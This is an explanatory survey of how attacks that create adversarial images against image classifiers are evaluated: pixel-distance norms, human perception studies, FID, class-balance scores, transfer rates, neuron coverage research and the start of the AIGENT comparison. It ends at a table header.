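# Evaluating adversarial image generators beyond L2 and L-infinity distance: naturalness, class balance and transferability

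## Adversarial images and the measures used to compare attack methods

An adversarial image is an image that someone has altered, or made from scratch, so that an image classifier gives it the wrong label although a person can still see what it shows. An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes in the pixels of an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. A procedure that produces adversarial images is called an attack method. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) collects more than a hundred attack methods of one kind alone. Researchers use attack methods to find weaknesses in classifiers and to train classifiers that are harder to fool, so they need a way to compare them. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural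 Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) observes that most papers measure how often the altered images fool the classifier and how far those images are from the originals.

Two attack methods can score the same on both of those numbers even if one produces plausible images and the other produces visible noise. They can also score the same if one causes every kind of error a classifier can make and the other causes only one.

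### Classifiers and attack methods

A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels is stored as a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe a classifier as a function that turns such a list into one number per class. These outputs lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, and the class with the largest output becomes the label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that two images that look alike can get different labels. They searched for the change that most increased a network's error and found alterations that people could hardly perceive but that made the network misclassify the image.

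The usual formal definition takes an original image x with correct class c, a classifier F, a distance D and a limit ε. An image x′ is then adversarial if

F(x) = c,  F(x′) ≠ c,  and D(x, x′) ≤ ε.

The classifier labels the original image correctly and the altered image incorrectly, and the two images are close. The limit ε on the distance between them is called the perturbation budget. Some attack methods, called unrestricted attacks, drop the closeness condition, for example by recolouring an object. But the condition remains standard. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for example, still starts from a picture of a panda and a second picture at a very small distance from it.

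An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, such as "bus" for a picture of a panda. Targeted attacks are harder, and how much harder depends on the target label. Carlini and Wagner therefore report results for a random wrong class, the easiest wrong class and the hardest.

Four attack methods recur throughout this literature. The oldest of them, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Training a network involves a loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets further from the correct label. The gradient of the loss gives, for each pixel, whether brightening that pixel a little would raise the loss or lower it. FGSM moves every pixel by the same amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

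x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x).

FGSM takes one step and very little computation. Goodfellow and colleagues explain why it works using a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. FGSM shifts each pixel by ε in the direction that raises the output, so with n pixels and weights of average size m, it adds ε·m·n to the output. At ε = 0.1 and 784 pixels, that is 78.4 times the average weight, though no pixel moves by more than a tenth of the scale. On MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28 handwritten digits, FGSM with ε = 0.25 made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

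Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step many times with a smaller step size, and after each step it returns any pixel that has changed too much to within the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from up to 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They took this as evidence, though not proof, that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

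The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier. It minimises the size of the change plus a weighted term that falls as the classifier moves towards the wrong answer. It succeeded on every image against a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. AutoAttack, which *DASH* (Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues, 2025) describes as a small ensemble of selected attack methods, is a common benchmark for defended models.

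The success rate of an attack method is the share of images on which it makes the attacked classifier err:

success rate = images that the classifier mislabels after the attack ÷ images attacked.

Khan, Madhukar and Sharma (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Input Generation via Neural Net Patching*, attacked 10,000 MNIST digits and fooled their classifier on 9,140 of them, a success rate of 91.4%. Software testing papers call this rate defect detection. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier assigns the intended wrong label. The success rate also includes images that the classifier would have got wrong without an attack (the clean error), unless the researchers remove them first.

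### Three ways to measure a change in pixels

The distances in common use all belong to one family, the Lp norms. Write d for the list of differences between the two images, one entry per pixel. Then:

- L0 is the number of pixels that differ at all.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²).
- L-infinity is the largest single difference, max(|d₁|, …, |dₙ|).

If every pixel in a 28-by-28 greyscale image of a digit changes by 0.1, the effect is like a thin haze. The L-infinity distance is 0.1 and the L2 distance is √(784 × 0.1²) = √7.84 = 2.8. If only 24 pixels change, each by 0.5, the result might look like a grey blot of four pixels by six. The L-infinity distance is then 0.5 and the L2 distance is √(24 × 0.5²) = √6, or about 2.45.

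| Change | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 784 pixels by 0.1 | 784 | 2.80 | 0.1 |
| 24 pixels by 0.5 | 24 | 2.45 | 0.5 |

The haze is five times closer to the original than the blot by L-infinity distance, but the blot is modestly closer by L2 and more than thirty times closer by L0. A researcher could therefore make either of two such attack methods look gentler by choosing the norm. The haze has exactly the values that Khan and colleagues list for FGSM on MNIST, with 784 pixels changed, an L2 distance of 2.8 and an L-infinity distance of 0.1. An attack method with an L-infinity limit benefits from changing all pixels at once, because once one pixel has changed by ε, changing the others by as much does not increase the L-infinity distance.

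To justify L-infinity, which became the usual choice, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a sensible classifier should not react to changes smaller than the precision of the image. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and so discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls this choice reasonable but arbitrary, since the number of changed pixels also matters to a human observer, not only the largest change. Carlini and Wagner did not choose a best distance metric and left constructing a good one to future research.

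Goodfellow (2018) gives a better argument for L-infinity in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*. He looked for pairs of MNIST digits from different classes that lie close together, leaving out the 1s, many of which look like 7s. The nearest pair in L0 differed in only 63 pixels. Another pair was 3.21 apart in L2, only slightly more than the 2.8 for the haze in the example above, but 0.996 apart in L-infinity, nearly the maximum. In L0, L1 (the sum of the absolute differences) and L2, a different digit was closer than a noisy copy of the same digit. L-infinity at least keeps real digits of different classes far apart. Goodfellow adds that uniform noise is a hard test for the other norms and that L0 and L1 can do better on other examples.

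### Why a small distance does not mean a similar look

Using any of these norms as a stand-in for human vision assumes that a small distance between two images is both necessary and sufficient for them to look the same. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argue in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that it is neither.

Two images can look almost identical and still be far apart in L0, L2 and L-infinity distance if one is a slightly shifted copy of the other. Suppose a digit 1 is a white bar, 20 pixels tall and 3 wide, on a black background, and the bar moves one pixel to the right. Twenty pixels on the left turn black and twenty on the right turn white. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the L0 distance is 40, L2 is √40 or about 6.3, and L-infinity is 1, the largest value possible. Hardly anyone would notice the shift. Sharif and colleagues measured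 the same effect on two small colour photographs, a dog and a horse, which earlier researchers had shifted and rotated slightly until a network labelled the dog a cat and the horse a truck. In both, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 pixel values had changed, L2 was at least 15.83 out of a maximum of 55.43, and L-infinity was at least 0.87. An attack method that searches only within a small distance of the original will never find such images, and a defence built around that limit gives no protection against them.

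A small distance may also not be sufficient for two images to look alike. The blot in the example has the smaller L2 distance but might well be the more noticeable of the two changes, and if it closes the gap in a 3, it can make the digit look like an 8. Sharif and colleagues ran three online studies, one for each norm, with 399 participants from the United States to test whether this happens at the budgets that researchers use.

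The researchers showed different groups of people different versions of the same images and asked each person to pick one of ten labels for each of 25 images. They did not ask how similar two images looked, because images can be similar in too many ways. If people who see the altered version name a different object from people who see the original, the two versions are certainly not alike, whereas agreement only makes similarity likely. One group saw unaltered images, a second saw adversarial images that fooled a network but were not designed to mislead people, and a third saw images at a comparable distance that the researchers had designed to mislead both people and the network. The networks came from Mądry and colleagues and were among the most resistant available at the time.

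For L0, the researchers used 75 MNIST digits. An existing attack method made the images for the second group, changing 4.90% of the pixels on average, about 38 of 784. For the third group, a member of the team edited the digits by hand in a photo editor, watching the network's output and changing as few pixels as possible. These edits changed 4.48% of the pixels, about 35. For L2 and L-infinity, the researchers used 100 images from CIFAR-10, which contains 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes. They made both groups of altered images with nearly the same attack method, but varied the Structural Similarity Index (SSIM), a score that compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images. They steered the second group's images towards a high SSIM with the original and the third group's towards a low one, within the same limit on the norm.

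| Norm and distance | Unaltered images | Made to fool the network | Made to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, just under 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The percentages give how often participants chose the correct label. The difference is most striking in the L0 row, where participants read the machine-made digits correctly 97% of the time and the hand-edited ones 3% of the time, even though the hand-edited digits had slightly fewer changed pixels. Their average confidence in the wrong readings was 4.19 out of 5. The number of changed pixels is therefore almost useless for predicting what a person will see, because that depends on which pixels are changed.

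The L2 and L-infinity rows need more careful interpretation. Sharif and colleagues found no accepted L2 limit in the literature and settled on 6 by trial. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, that amounts to changing every value by about 0.11. The L-infinity limit of 0.1 came from Goodfellow and colleagues, but it is large for colour photographs, and even images that were not designed to mislead people lowered participants' accuracy by 12 percentage points. Khan and colleagues used a limit of 0.03 when they ran AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and the study does not show that people would misread images at that limit. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that a lower limit might be enough to ensure similarity, though it might also prevent attack methods from finding any adversarial images. They argue that a limit alone does not rule out visible changes in published adversarial images, without claiming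 that those images have them. The table supports this argument well.

SSIM has the same two faults as the norm, even though it is closer to human vision and separated the two groups of altered images well. It gives some similar images low scores, such as the slightly transformed horse, which scores only 0.36 out of 1 against its original. It also gives some different images high scores. Two pictures of different animals score 0.89, and a portrait scores 0.95 against a version with another person's face. Adding uniform noise to the originals gives 0.77 and 0.87 respectively, so by SSIM a different animal is closer to the original than a noisy copy is. Combining several measures does not automatically help either. Requiring images to meet every condition still excludes any similar images that one condition wrongly excludes, and accepting images that meet at least one condition still admits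 any dissimilar images that one wrongly admits. Sharif and colleagues recommended that researchers keep using such measures but also test their images on people.

Seven years later, Nafi and colleagues wrote that small norms still do not always give images that look alike to people. To judge their own images, they reported SSIM, the Fréchet Inception Distance, and LPIPS, which compares two images using features learned by a neural network.

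### Naturalness: the Fréchet Inception Distance

Naturalness means how far an adversarial image, or a set of them, looks like ordinary unmodified images. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) tries to capture it for whole sets. It comes from work on programs that generate pictures, where no original exists to compare a picture with. The calculation runs as follows. Feed every image in the first set to Inception-v3, a network trained to label photographs, and record the activations of its final pooling layer, a list of 2,048 numbers (features) per image. Work out the mean of each feature over the set, and how the features vary together. Do the same for the second set. Then treat each set as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud of points with that mean and that variation, and compute the distance between the two clouds:

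FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the lists of means, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the tables of variances and covariances, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a table. Lower values mean that the sets are more alike, and 0 means that the two clouds coincide.

For a single feature, the FID formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where μ is the mean and σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on ordinary images, and mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1.1 on adversarial images. Then FID = 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, with half coming from the shift in the mean and half from the wider spread.

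FID compares the feature statistics of whole sets of images, whereas the pixel distances compare each adversarial image with its own original. Shifting every image by one pixel produces a large L2 distance but might well leave those statistics nearly unchanged. Harel-Canada and colleagues chose FID partly because its inventors had found that it agrees well with human judgements of quality, but they did not use it on MNIST because its underlying network was trained on photographs rather than digits. FID also needs a fair number of images. Nafi and colleagues decided against using it to guide their attack method because the value is noisy on small batches.

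### Class balance: the Pielou score

An attack method can succeed on every image yet expose only one weakness, such as a classifier's tendency to label altered digits as 8s. Class balance, which Harel-Canada and colleagues call output impartiality, is how evenly the classifier's labels for the adversarial images are spread across the classes. They measured it with Pielou's evenness, a formula ecologists use to measure how evenly the animals in a habitat are divided among species, and they say they were the first to apply it to sets of test images.

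Let pᵢ be the share of adversarial images that receive label i, and K the number of classes. The Pielou score is the entropy of the labels divided by the largest value that the entropy can take:

J = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_K log p_K) ÷ log K.

The score is 0 when all images get the same label and 1 when every label is equally common. The base of the logarithm does not affect it. Khan and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign or the division by log K, which would give values of zero or below. The scores they report lie between 0 and 1, so they presumably computed the standard version.

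If one of ten classes takes half of all outputs, the other nine share the rest at about 5.6% each. In natural logarithms, the dominant class contributes 0.5 × 0.693 = 0.347 to the entropy and the other nine together contribute 0.5 × 2.890 = 1.445. The entropy is therefore 1.792, and dividing it by the maximum, log 10 = 2.303, gives a score of 0.78. This score suggests fairly balanced outputs, even though the attack method sends half of its images to the same label. An even spread over six classes would get exactly the same score, while an even split between two classes would get 0.30.

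The score also depends on the input images. An untargeted attack on images of 4s may well produce mostly 9s, whatever the attack method. Harel-Canada and colleagues therefore started every test set with equal numbers of images from each class, and Khan and colleagues used 50 original images per class.

### Transfer rate and adversarial training

FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack all need the inner workings of the classifier in order to compute gradients. An attacker often has no such access. Szegedy and colleagues had already noticed a way round this: the same alteration that fooled one network could fool another that had learned from different images. So an attacker can make adversarial images on a model of their own, the surrogate model, and then try them on the model they really want to fool, the target model (or victim model, as Wang and colleagues have it). The transfer rate is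 the share of those images that the target model misclassifies:

transfer rate = images made on the surrogate that the target mislabels ÷ images made on the surrogate.

If an attack method uses a surrogate model to make 1,000 adversarial images and the target model mislabels 300 of them, the transfer rate is 30%. Papers should state which images they count in the denominator, because some of the 1,000 may not have fooled the surrogate. If only 800 did, and 280 of those also fool the target, the transfer rate among the successful images is 35%.

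Transfer also matters to defenders. Goodfellow explains that some defences seem to work only because they deny the attacker a useful gradient, which is called gradient masking. The boundaries between the classes remain as weak as before, so images made on another model still fool the defended model. A success rate measured only by direct attack does not reveal this weakness.

Adversarial training has held up best as a defence. It generates adversarial images during training, gives them the correct labels, and trains the network on them. Mądry and colleagues described this as a game with two moves, one that finds the change within the budget that gives the highest loss for the current network, and one that adjusts the network to make that highest loss as small as possible. They used PGD to find the changes. Their CIFAR-10 model classified 46% of images correctly under the strongest direct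 attacks they tried and 64% under transferred attacks. On MNIST the figures were 89% and 95%. The result of Sharif and colleagues raises a problem for this defence, because if the budget permits changes that make a picture look like something else to people, training on the old label teaches the network to disagree with them.

Goodfellow and colleagues had tried an earlier version with FGSM, in which half of the training loss came from ordinary digits and half from adversarial ones. FGSM fooled the ordinary network on 89.4% of MNIST images and the adversarially trained one on 17.9%. They also tested each network on images made on the other. Images made on the ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, while images made on the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time, so the transfer rate for this pair depended heavily on which network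 served as the surrogate. The adversarially trained network was fooled slightly more often by the borrowed images (19.6%) than by images made on it directly (17.9%), although an attacker with full access should never do worse than one without it. Most likely, single-step FGSM was no longer finding the worst images for that network, in which case the 17.9% understates how vulnerable the network is.

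## The 2020 neuron coverage study: success, naturalness and class balance measured together

Software testers often use code coverage, the share of a program's lines that ran at least once during the tests, to judge whether they have tested enough. Tests can't reveal a bug in a line that never ran. But code coverage is nearly useless for a neural network, because every input runs through the same few lines of arithmetic and what the network has learned is in its weights. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) reached 100% code coverage on each of fifteen networks with ten randomly chosen inputs, and proposed counting neurons instead of lines.

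Neuron coverage soon became a goal for programs that generate test images, and in 2020 Harel-Canada and colleagues asked whether images with higher coverage were better tests. They judged each set of images by whether the images fooled the classifier, looked natural, and led the classifier to predict many different labels. Khan and colleagues later used the same three criteria to rank attack methods.

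### Neuron coverage and why testers wanted more of it

A neuron is one of the small units that make up a network. It adds up its weighted inputs, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result, its activation, to the next layer. A neuron counts as covered if its activation exceeds a threshold t for at least one image in the set:

neuron coverage = neurons with activation above t on at least one image ÷ all neurons.

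Pei and colleagues illustrate neuron coverage with a toy network of eight neurons that sorts pictures into cars and faces. A picture of a red car activates five of the neurons, so its coverage is 5/8, or 62.5%.

They wanted to raise coverage because they believed that each neuron tends to detect its own feature. A neuron that stays inactive throughout the tests would then represent an untested rule. Suppose the toy network mistakes a clown for a car because the neurons for "nose" and "red" are both active. Random test images will hardly ever include a clown, so testers will miss the error. Measuring neuron coverage wouldn't reveal it either. A red car activates one of these neurons and an ordinary face activates the other, so the two pictures cover both neurons without testing the combination.

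Pei and colleagues' program, DeepXplore, takes several networks trained for the same task and alters an image until one of them disagrees with the rest. It can also try to activate neurons that have been inactive so far. In three runs on 2,000 MNIST digits, adding this second goal raised neuron coverage by just over one percentage point each time but reduced the number of disagreements found by 10% to 14%. Pei and colleagues accepted this loss because the images became more diverse, and they argued that a large number of errors means little if all of them have the same cause.

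The argument is sound, and it also justifies measuring class balance. But their measure of diversity was the average L1 distance between the new images and the original, which shows how much the images changed, so twenty images that had all changed in the same way could still score well.

Other testing programs followed, including DeepTest (2018), which used coverage to guide its alterations of driving scenes, and DeepGauge (2018), which introduced five finer coverage criteria. DeepGauge also reported that adding adversarial images to an ordinary test set raised coverage on most of these criteria, which seemed to confirm that tests with higher coverage find more faults.

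### How the 2020 study raised coverage

Ordinary attack methods barely change neuron coverage. To obtain sets of images that differed in it, Harel-Canada and colleagues added a term to the Carlini-Wagner attack and to PGD. The extended Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the change δ to an image x that minimises

α · L(x + δ) + ‖δ‖ + λ · (D₁ + D₂ + …).

L falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong label, ‖δ‖ is the L-infinity size of the change, and α sets the balance between the two. Each of the new D terms measures how unevenly activation is spread across the neurons in one layer, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution. It is 0 if all neurons in the layer are equally active, and it grows as activation concentrates in a few of them. A larger weight λ therefore pushes every neuron's activation towards the layer's average, and coverage rises if this lifts enough inactive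 neurons over the threshold.

The study used eight models with 478 to 563,210 neurons. Four classify MNIST digits, two classify CIFAR-10 photographs, and two predict a steering angle from the view through a car's windscreen. The researchers divided the steering angles into 25 intervals of 2 degrees to treat them as classes. They ran untargeted attacks with seven values of λ from 0 to 100,000, three perturbation budgets for PGD (0.1, 0.2 and 0.3) and three confidence settings for Carlini-Wagner. They also varied the layer that the new term acted on.

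Each run produced a test suite of 100 altered images, made from equal numbers of originals per class. The 2,095 suites contained over 200,000 images. The fixed size matters because adding images to a set can raise its neuron coverage but never lower it.

For each suite the researchers computed coverage at four thresholds: 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75. Average coverage of the original images was 86% at the lowest threshold and 1.2% at the highest. At a threshold of 0.2, the attacks raised coverage by an average of 17% of its original value. But for one of the steering models, average coverage at a threshold of 0.75 fell by 16%.

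### The Inception Score

The success rate and the Pielou score gave the researchers two of their three outcomes. For naturalness they used FID together with an older measure from work on picture-generating programs, the Inception Score. It uses the probabilities that the Inception network assigns to its own list of labels:

Inception Score = exp(average over images of KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y))).

Here p(y|x) is the list of label probabilities for one image, p(y) is the average of those lists over the whole set, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The score is high if Inception gives each image one label with high probability and the labels differ from image to image. If it gives every image a single label with probability 1 and divides the images evenly among ten labels, the score is 10. If it gives every image the same probabilities, the score is 1. A higher score is better, unlike FID, where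 lower is better.

The Inception Score does not compare the generated images with ordinary ones, so it measures naturalness only by whether the images are recognisable to Inception. The score also rises with the variety of labels, so it partly measures class balance, although the labels come from Inception and not from the classifier under attack.

The naturalness results come from only four models. Harel-Canada and colleagues left out MNIST because both naturalness measures suit photographs, which generally have a foreground and a background, rather than heavily processed digits. The study therefore measured only two of its three outcomes for half of the models. The FID values are also unreliable, because 100 images are far too few.

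### Results

The researchers tested the hypothesis that coverage has a strong positive correlation with each outcome, which they took to mean a coefficient of 0.7 or more. Eight models, two attack methods and four thresholds gave 64 correlations with success rate and 64 with class balance. Naturalness also had 64, using four models and two measures. In the table, a positive correlation with naturalness means that the Inception Score rose with coverage or that FID fell. The first two columns of figures are the paper's own totals, and the last two are counts from its tables of coefficients.

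| Outcome | Strong positive | Negative | Positive, at least 0.3 | Negative, at least 0.3 in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 2 | 33 | 9 | 10 |
| Naturalness | 1 | 44 | 7 | 33 |
| Class balance | 3 | 21 | 19 | 4 |

Neuron coverage is clearly not a usable proxy for success, naturalness or class balance. Raising it does harm in some rows of the table but not in others.

Most of the 33 negative coefficients for success rate are weak. Among the success-rate coefficients with an absolute value of at least 0.3, almost as many are positive as negative, so the data show no consistent relation in either direction.

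The case against coverage is strongest for naturalness, where sizeable negative correlations outnumber positive ones by 33 to 7. Harel-Canada and colleagues illustrate this with two suites. One has a coverage of 0.29, an Inception Score of 1.97 and an FID of 0.10. The other, whose images are visibly noisier, has a coverage of 0.33, an Inception Score of 1.48 and an FID of 2.96. But the paper goes too far in claiming that raising coverage "invariably" increases FID, because 8 of its 32 FID coefficients are negative. The total of 44 also includes coefficients that were not statistically significant, which the researchers had said they would discount. The 64 results are also far from independent, since the four thresholds and two naturalness measures all describe the same images.

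The paper's abstract reports that higher coverage leads to more biased predictions, but 39 of the 60 correlations that the researchers could calculate between coverage and class balance are positive. Averaged over the models, the correlation is positive for both attack methods at all four thresholds. Most of the individual correlations are small, but of the sizeable ones, 19 are positive and 4 are negative.

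The results for individual models are the best argument for measuring all three outcomes. For the larger of the two fully connected MNIST networks, coverage at a threshold of 0.2 correlated at 0.76 with the success rate of the Carlini-Wagner attack and at −0.70 with class balance. Suites with higher coverage tended to fool the network more often, but into fewer classes. For one of the CIFAR-10 networks, with the same attack and threshold, coverage correlated at 0.59 with success rate, −0.87 with the Inception Score and 0.76 with FID, so suites with higher coverage tended to succeed more often but look less natural. Someone who measured only the success rate would have concluded in both cases that higher coverage made better tests.

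### Why coverage might favour certain classes

The main evidence for the claim about biased outputs comes from a separate experiment. Harel-Canada and colleagues suspected that some classes already activate more neurons than others, so an attack method that has to raise coverage could make every image resemble the class with the highest coverage. Pei and colleagues had earlier found that different classes activate different neurons. In one of their MNIST networks, where a digit activated about 84 of 268 neurons, two digits of the same class shared 74 active neurons, while two digits of different classes shared 46.

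To check the idea, Harel-Canada and colleagues measured the coverage of 100 unaltered digits from each class at ten thresholds and ranked the classes. The 8s ranked highest, with an average rank of 2.1, and the 6s lowest, with 8.6. The researchers then took 30 digits per class that the network had labelled correctly and altered them to raise coverage. Coverage rose by about 40%, and the network labelled 45% of the altered images as 8s. The 6s, 1s and 9s, which had all ranked low, were among the rarest labels.

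This fits the explanation well, but the experiment covers only one network and includes no run of the same attack without the added term. An 8 contains strokes of many other digits, so an ordinary attack might also produce a lot of 8s. The reported Pielou score of 0.26 cannot be right, at least by the formula in the paper. If one of ten classes has 45% of the labels, the lowest possible score is 0.30, which occurs when a single other class has the remaining 55%. If the other nine classes shared the remainder evenly, the score would be 0.82. The outputs were skewed, but probably much less than 0.26 suggests.

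The finding that classes use different neurons also counts against the explanation. If 8s and 6s activate different neurons, a set of images that resembles both should cover more neurons than a set of 8s alone. That may be why so many of the correlations with class balance are positive.

### Coverage and attack strength are entangled

An attack method that also has to even out activations is pursuing an extra goal, which can get in the way of fooling the classifier. Harel-Canada and colleagues report the average success rate at each weight:

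| Weight λ | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 65% | 53% | 51% | 48% | 43% | 38% | 35% |

The success rate falls by nearly half as the weight increases, and the study also uses the weight to raise coverage. Coverage and success could therefore be negatively correlated even if coverage itself had no effect on success. Other settings may push the correlation in the opposite direction. Each coefficient pools about 130 suites with different budgets or confidence settings, and a larger budget probably makes an attack more successful, less natural and more likely to activate unusual neurons.

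Separating these effects would require comparing suites made with the same weight and budget that happened to differ in coverage, and the paper contains no such comparison. In the introduction, the researchers say that they show only a lack of correlation, not causation, and that they do not consider coverage useless. The design supports no more than this, so the abstract's statement that higher coverage "leads to fewer defects detected" is too strong.

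As a second check, without the added term, Harel-Canada and colleagues ran the published versions of DeepXplore and DeepTest, which raise coverage by other means, on digits and driving scenes. For DeepXplore, no correlation was strong enough to support any of the three hypotheses. For DeepTest, only the correlation for class balance at a threshold of 0.5 was strong enough. Both programs turned many driving scenes completely white while keeping the original steering angle as the correct answer. No driver could steer by a white image, so an "error" on one is not evidence about the model, but it would still count toward the success rate.

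Naturalness and class balance were both existing ideas. DeepXplore and DeepTest had aimed for realistic images, and software testers already had a rule that tests should produce many different outputs. Harel-Canada and colleagues added automatic measurements of both, alongside the success rate, and recommended that test generators optimise several goals at once.

### What later studies found

Other researchers had questioned coverage in 2019, but only as a guide to faults or robustness. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that adversarial images occur throughout the finely divided space that such criteria define, while natural images are very sparse in it. On this view, testing programs found faults because they searched for adversarial images, and high coverage contributed little.

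Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, trained 25 networks and retrained each on adversarial images from three attack methods, giving 100 networks in total. They compared each network's neuron coverage with an estimate of the smallest change to an image that could alter its label, and found weak negative correlations, between −0.16 and −0.29. They measured coverage on the same standard test images for every network, so these correlations reflect differences between networks, not between sets of images. Their retraining result is more relevant to testers. Adversarial images that raised coverage more did not make the retrained networks more robust, under any of the coverage criteria they used.

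The replication study *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) confirmed an earlier finding that coverage-guided testing is less effective than gradient-based attacks at both uncovering errors and making networks more robust.

Some researchers responded by designing better criteria. In 2023 Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage (NLC), which drops the threshold and measures how much the activations in each layer vary and how they vary together. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example to show a problem with measuring variance. If a neuron's activation is +10 on one image and −10 on another, the variance is 100. Adding two images with activations of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger set can hardly be a worse test. Yuan and colleagues avoided such drops by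 ignoring any image that would lower the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the images. The same four images score 62.5 if the two with smaller activations come first and 100 if they come last. When Kim and colleagues shuffled a standard set of test photographs 20 times, NLC varied by up to 10.4%.

Kim and colleagues also object to how Yuan and colleagues tested NLC. Yuan and colleagues assumed that a good criterion must score adversarial images above ordinary test images, because adversarial images reveal more faults. Kim and colleagues argue that coverage and the ability to reveal faults are separate properties, and that a set made up entirely of unusual cases may reveal many faults while covering little.

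They also made 101 faulty versions of CIFAR-10 networks by planting typical programming mistakes in them. Ordinary test images exposed 44 of these faults. Altered images that lay closer to the boundary between classes, but still got the same label as before, exposed 46. The difference is too small to matter, but the altered images had all failed as attacks, since their labels didn't change. A set of images can therefore be a good test of a model even if essentially none of them succeed as attacks.

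Diversity proved just as hard to define. Yuan and colleagues had assumed that 10,000 real photographs are more diverse than 10,000 noisy copies of 100 photographs. Kim and colleagues compared how strongly such sets activate the neurons. Copies of 100 well-chosen CIFAR-10 photographs differed from the full set by only 0.00008 on their scale, while copies of 100 similar photographs differed by 0.011, more than a hundred times as much. To a person, the first set would still look like 100 repeated pictures. A set can therefore have diverse activations but repetitive content, and the Pielou score measures neither because it uses only the output labels.

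Kim and colleagues mention one coverage criterion, Input Domain Coverage, that does correlate strongly with fault detection. It ignores the classifier's neurons and measures how well the test images fill a space of image features learned by a separate network. They recommend judging any new criterion by real or deliberately planted faults of many kinds, because studies of coverage have so far relied almost entirely on adversarial images.

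## The AIGENT comparison: how the ranking of attack methods changes with the measure

Khan and colleagues added pixel distances and a test on a retrained network to the three criteria of Harel-Canada and colleagues. They wanted to show that their own attack method, AIGENT, makes better adversarial images than six others. In their figures for MNIST digits, ranking the attack methods by L-infinity distance gives nearly the reverse of ranking them by FID, a result they do not discuss.

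### AIGENT and its six competitors

AIGENT (Adversarial Input Generator) changes the network first and the image second. It looks for a patch, a small change to some of the network's weights that makes the network mislabel the image. Solving for the whole network at once would take too long, so AIGENT patches a middle layer, records the activations that the patch produces, and makes them the target for the front half of the network. It keeps halving in this way until it reaches the first layer, where the weights multiply the pixels directly. Changing pixels there can have the same effect as changing weights, so AIGENT solves for the pixel changes that match the patch and restores the original weights. For example, suppose a first-layer neuron applies weights of 2 and −1 to two pixels with values 0.5 and 0.4, giving a sum of 0.6. Raising the first weight to 2.4 brings the sum to 0.8, as does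 keeping the weight at 2 and brightening the first pixel to 0.6.

This procedure can miss adversarial images. Each neuron in these networks outputs its sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise, and AIGENT keeps each neuron in the same one of these two states as for the original image. This keeps the equations linear, but it means AIGENT cannot find adversarial images that require some neurons to switch states. Trying every combination of states is impractical even for a tiny network, since 50 neurons have 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion.

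Khan and colleagues compared AIGENT with FGSM, AutoAttack, DeepXplore, DLFuzz, Output Diversification and a method they list only as "Black Box", a term for attacks that don't use the network's inner workings. *DLFuzz* (2018) describes a program that, like DeepXplore, alters images to raise neuron coverage. Unlike DeepXplore, it needs only one network. It counts an error whenever the altered image gets a different label from the original, so an alteration that corrected a wrong label would also count as an error. *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) introduces Output Diversification for attacks both with and without access to the network's inner workings.

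The black-box attack seems to make changes of one fixed size across the whole image, as FGSM does, but more than twice as large. Its L-infinity distance is 0.23 on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and its L2 distances are 6.58 and 13.04 respectively. Changing every value in an image by exactly 60 of the 255 brightness steps would give nearly the same L2 distances, 6.59 and 13.04.

### The MNIST results

Khan and colleagues ran AIGENT on MNIST in two settings, one with a stricter standard for image quality and one tuned for a higher success rate. The number in brackets is the row's rank on that measure, where 1 is best. Lower values are better for the first four measures, and higher values for the last two.

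| Attack method | L-infinity | L2 | Pixels changed | FID | Pielou score | Success rate |
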